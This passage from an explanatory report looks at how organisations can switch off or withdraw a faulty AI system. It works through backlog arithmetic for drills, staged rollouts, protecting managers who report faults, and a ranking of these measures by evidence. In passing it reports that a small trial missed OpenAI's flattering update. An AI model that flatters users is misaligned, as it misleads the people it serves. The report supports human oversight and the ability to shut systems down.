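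To see what a rehearsal can measure, suppose an office receives 10,000 cases a day. An AI system handles 8,000 of them and staff handle the other 2,000, though staff can manage 4,000 in an emergency. If the office switches off the AI, 6,000 cases a day go unhandled, so 30,000 are waiting after five days. If a replacement then raises the office's total capacity to 12,000 cases a day, the office clears only 2,000 more than arrive each day and needs another 15 days to catch up.

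A drill would measure how long the office takes to decide, to revert and to recover. The time to decide runs from the first clear sign of a fault until someone orders the system off. During that time, the AI keeps handling 8,000 cases a day. The time to revert runs from that order until the replacement is working, which is five days here. The time to recover is how long it then takes to clear the backlog, which is 15 days. With these capacities, each extra day spent reverting adds three days of recovery.

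| What the drill finds | Cases waiting when the replacement starts | Days to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 30,000 | 15 |
| The replacement is ready after two days | 12,000 | 6 |
| Staff manage only 3,000 cases a day | 35,000 | 17.5 |
| The office takes two days to decide, and has to redo the AI's work from those days | 46,000 | 23 |
| The replacement brings capacity to only 10,500 | 30,000 | 60 |

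The last row is the most worrying, because a one-eighth shortfall in total capacity makes recovery take four times as long. The original plan may also require too much of staff. If the replacement handles 8,000 cases a day, as the AI did, the office reaches 12,000 only if staff keep working at their emergency rate of 4,000 for 20 days. If they went back to 2,000 once the replacement arrived, the office would handle only as many cases as it received, and the backlog would not shrink.

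Switching the AI off for half a day in a live drill would leave 3,000 cases waiting, and the office would need another day and a half to clear them with the AI back on and staff working at their emergency rate. The office could first limit the drill to a single type of case, or have managers talk through an imagined fault instead. The discussion would cause very little disruption, but it would show only how long managers take to decide. A hospital should not risk patients for a drill, but it could have staff assess copies of past cases without the AI.

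Drills can also give false reassurance. Managers may choose a quiet day and warn everyone beforehand, and half a day is too short to show whether staff can work at an emergency rate for weeks. More importantly, everybody in a drill knows the system is coming back, and nobody has to admit that buying it was a mistake. Rehearsal can lower switching costs, but there is little reason to expect it to stop escalation of commitment. Rehearsal is still uncommon for AI, judging by ISACA's poll.

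### Release in stages

An organisation can give a new system to a few users, look for faults while little depends on it, and extend it to more users only if the results are good. CrowdStrike promised to do this after its faulty update.

Suppose a developer with a million users has an update that harms one user in 1,000. If the developer releases the update to 1 percent of users first, it can expect to harm about 10 people before it notices, compared with 1,000 if it releases the update to everyone. Starting with a small group is much less useful for rare faults, because if the update harms one user in 100,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that nobody in the first group has the problem.

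A staged rollout can also miss a fault that nobody is checking for, as happened in OpenAI's small trial of its flattering update. Other faults take longer to appear than any stage lasts. A deployer can guard against these slower faults by keeping one department on the old procedure for a year, which provides a group to compare with the AI's users and staff who can still do the work by hand. However, that department goes without any benefit the AI brings, and the organisation has to maintain two procedures.

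### Stop penalising people who stop

People who report a failing system often suffer for it, even when no rule penalizes them. At the Argentine bank, an officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year later managed 15 percent fewer firms. If the officer kept quiet and a successor exposed the problem, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times larger. A successor who reported bad news within six months of taking over suffered no such damage. Hertzberg and colleagues also found that rotation did not change reporting by the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably more secure.

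A company could copy this six-month period by telling each new manager of an AI system that faults reported in their first six months will not count against them. It could also judge managers on how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. Simonson and Staw found that judging people this way reduced escalation, as did making a bad result less threatening to the person responsible.

That evidence has since weakened. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), as a failure. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible but did not reproduce its results on accountability, so they ran a second experiment with a stronger version. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan also found no support, in the working organisation they studied, for another laboratory recommendation to reduce the risk of project failure.

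Removing penalties can protect careless managers as well as honest ones. One answer is to protect managers from punishment for reporting a problem, but still require those who ignored warnings before buying the system to explain why. Staff may still not believe that they will be protected. The Argentine officers lost business through ordinary decisions about who would manage which firms, and a company that promotes only people with successful launches would penalise withdrawal in the same way.

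Penalties in contracts, such as uptime credits and minimum payments, are easier to find and change.

### Which measures have the best evidence

The ranking below reflects how well the evidence supports each measure, which is different from how much good it would do.

| Measure | Best evidence | Tests on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A new decision-maker | Records from banks in the United States, India and Argentina | None published |
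| 2. A working fallback | Real withdrawals, and work during outages | Real cases, but no controlled test of withdrawal |
| 3. No penalty for stopping | Career records from one bank, with conflicting experiments | None published |
| 4. Limits set in advance | Laboratory experiments | Developers use them, with no measured effect on withdrawal |
| 5. Rehearsal | Companies' accounts of failures in ordinary software | Some organisations rehearse, but none has published results |
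| 6. Release in stages | Common practice in software | Developers use it, with no measured effect on withdrawal |

Bringing in a new decision-maker ranks first because several studies of real decisions support it, and the retirements at the Indian banks were unrelated to the banks' performance. The Indian banks also show that newcomers can be too cautious. Fallbacks rank second because the evidence for them is less rigorous, though some of it comes from AI systems. Promising an amnesty ranks third, narrowly ahead of setting limits in advance. The bank's records are good evidence that penalties suppress bad news, but the promise of an amnesty is untested. Advance limits have been tested, but they have worked mainly on people with little at stake.

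Rehearsal ranks low because few people have measured its effect, but it would be one of the easiest measures to test. A company with 40 similar offices could choose 20 at random to practise working without their AI system for half a day every three months. After a year, it could switch the system off for a day in all 40 and compare how many cases each office left waiting.
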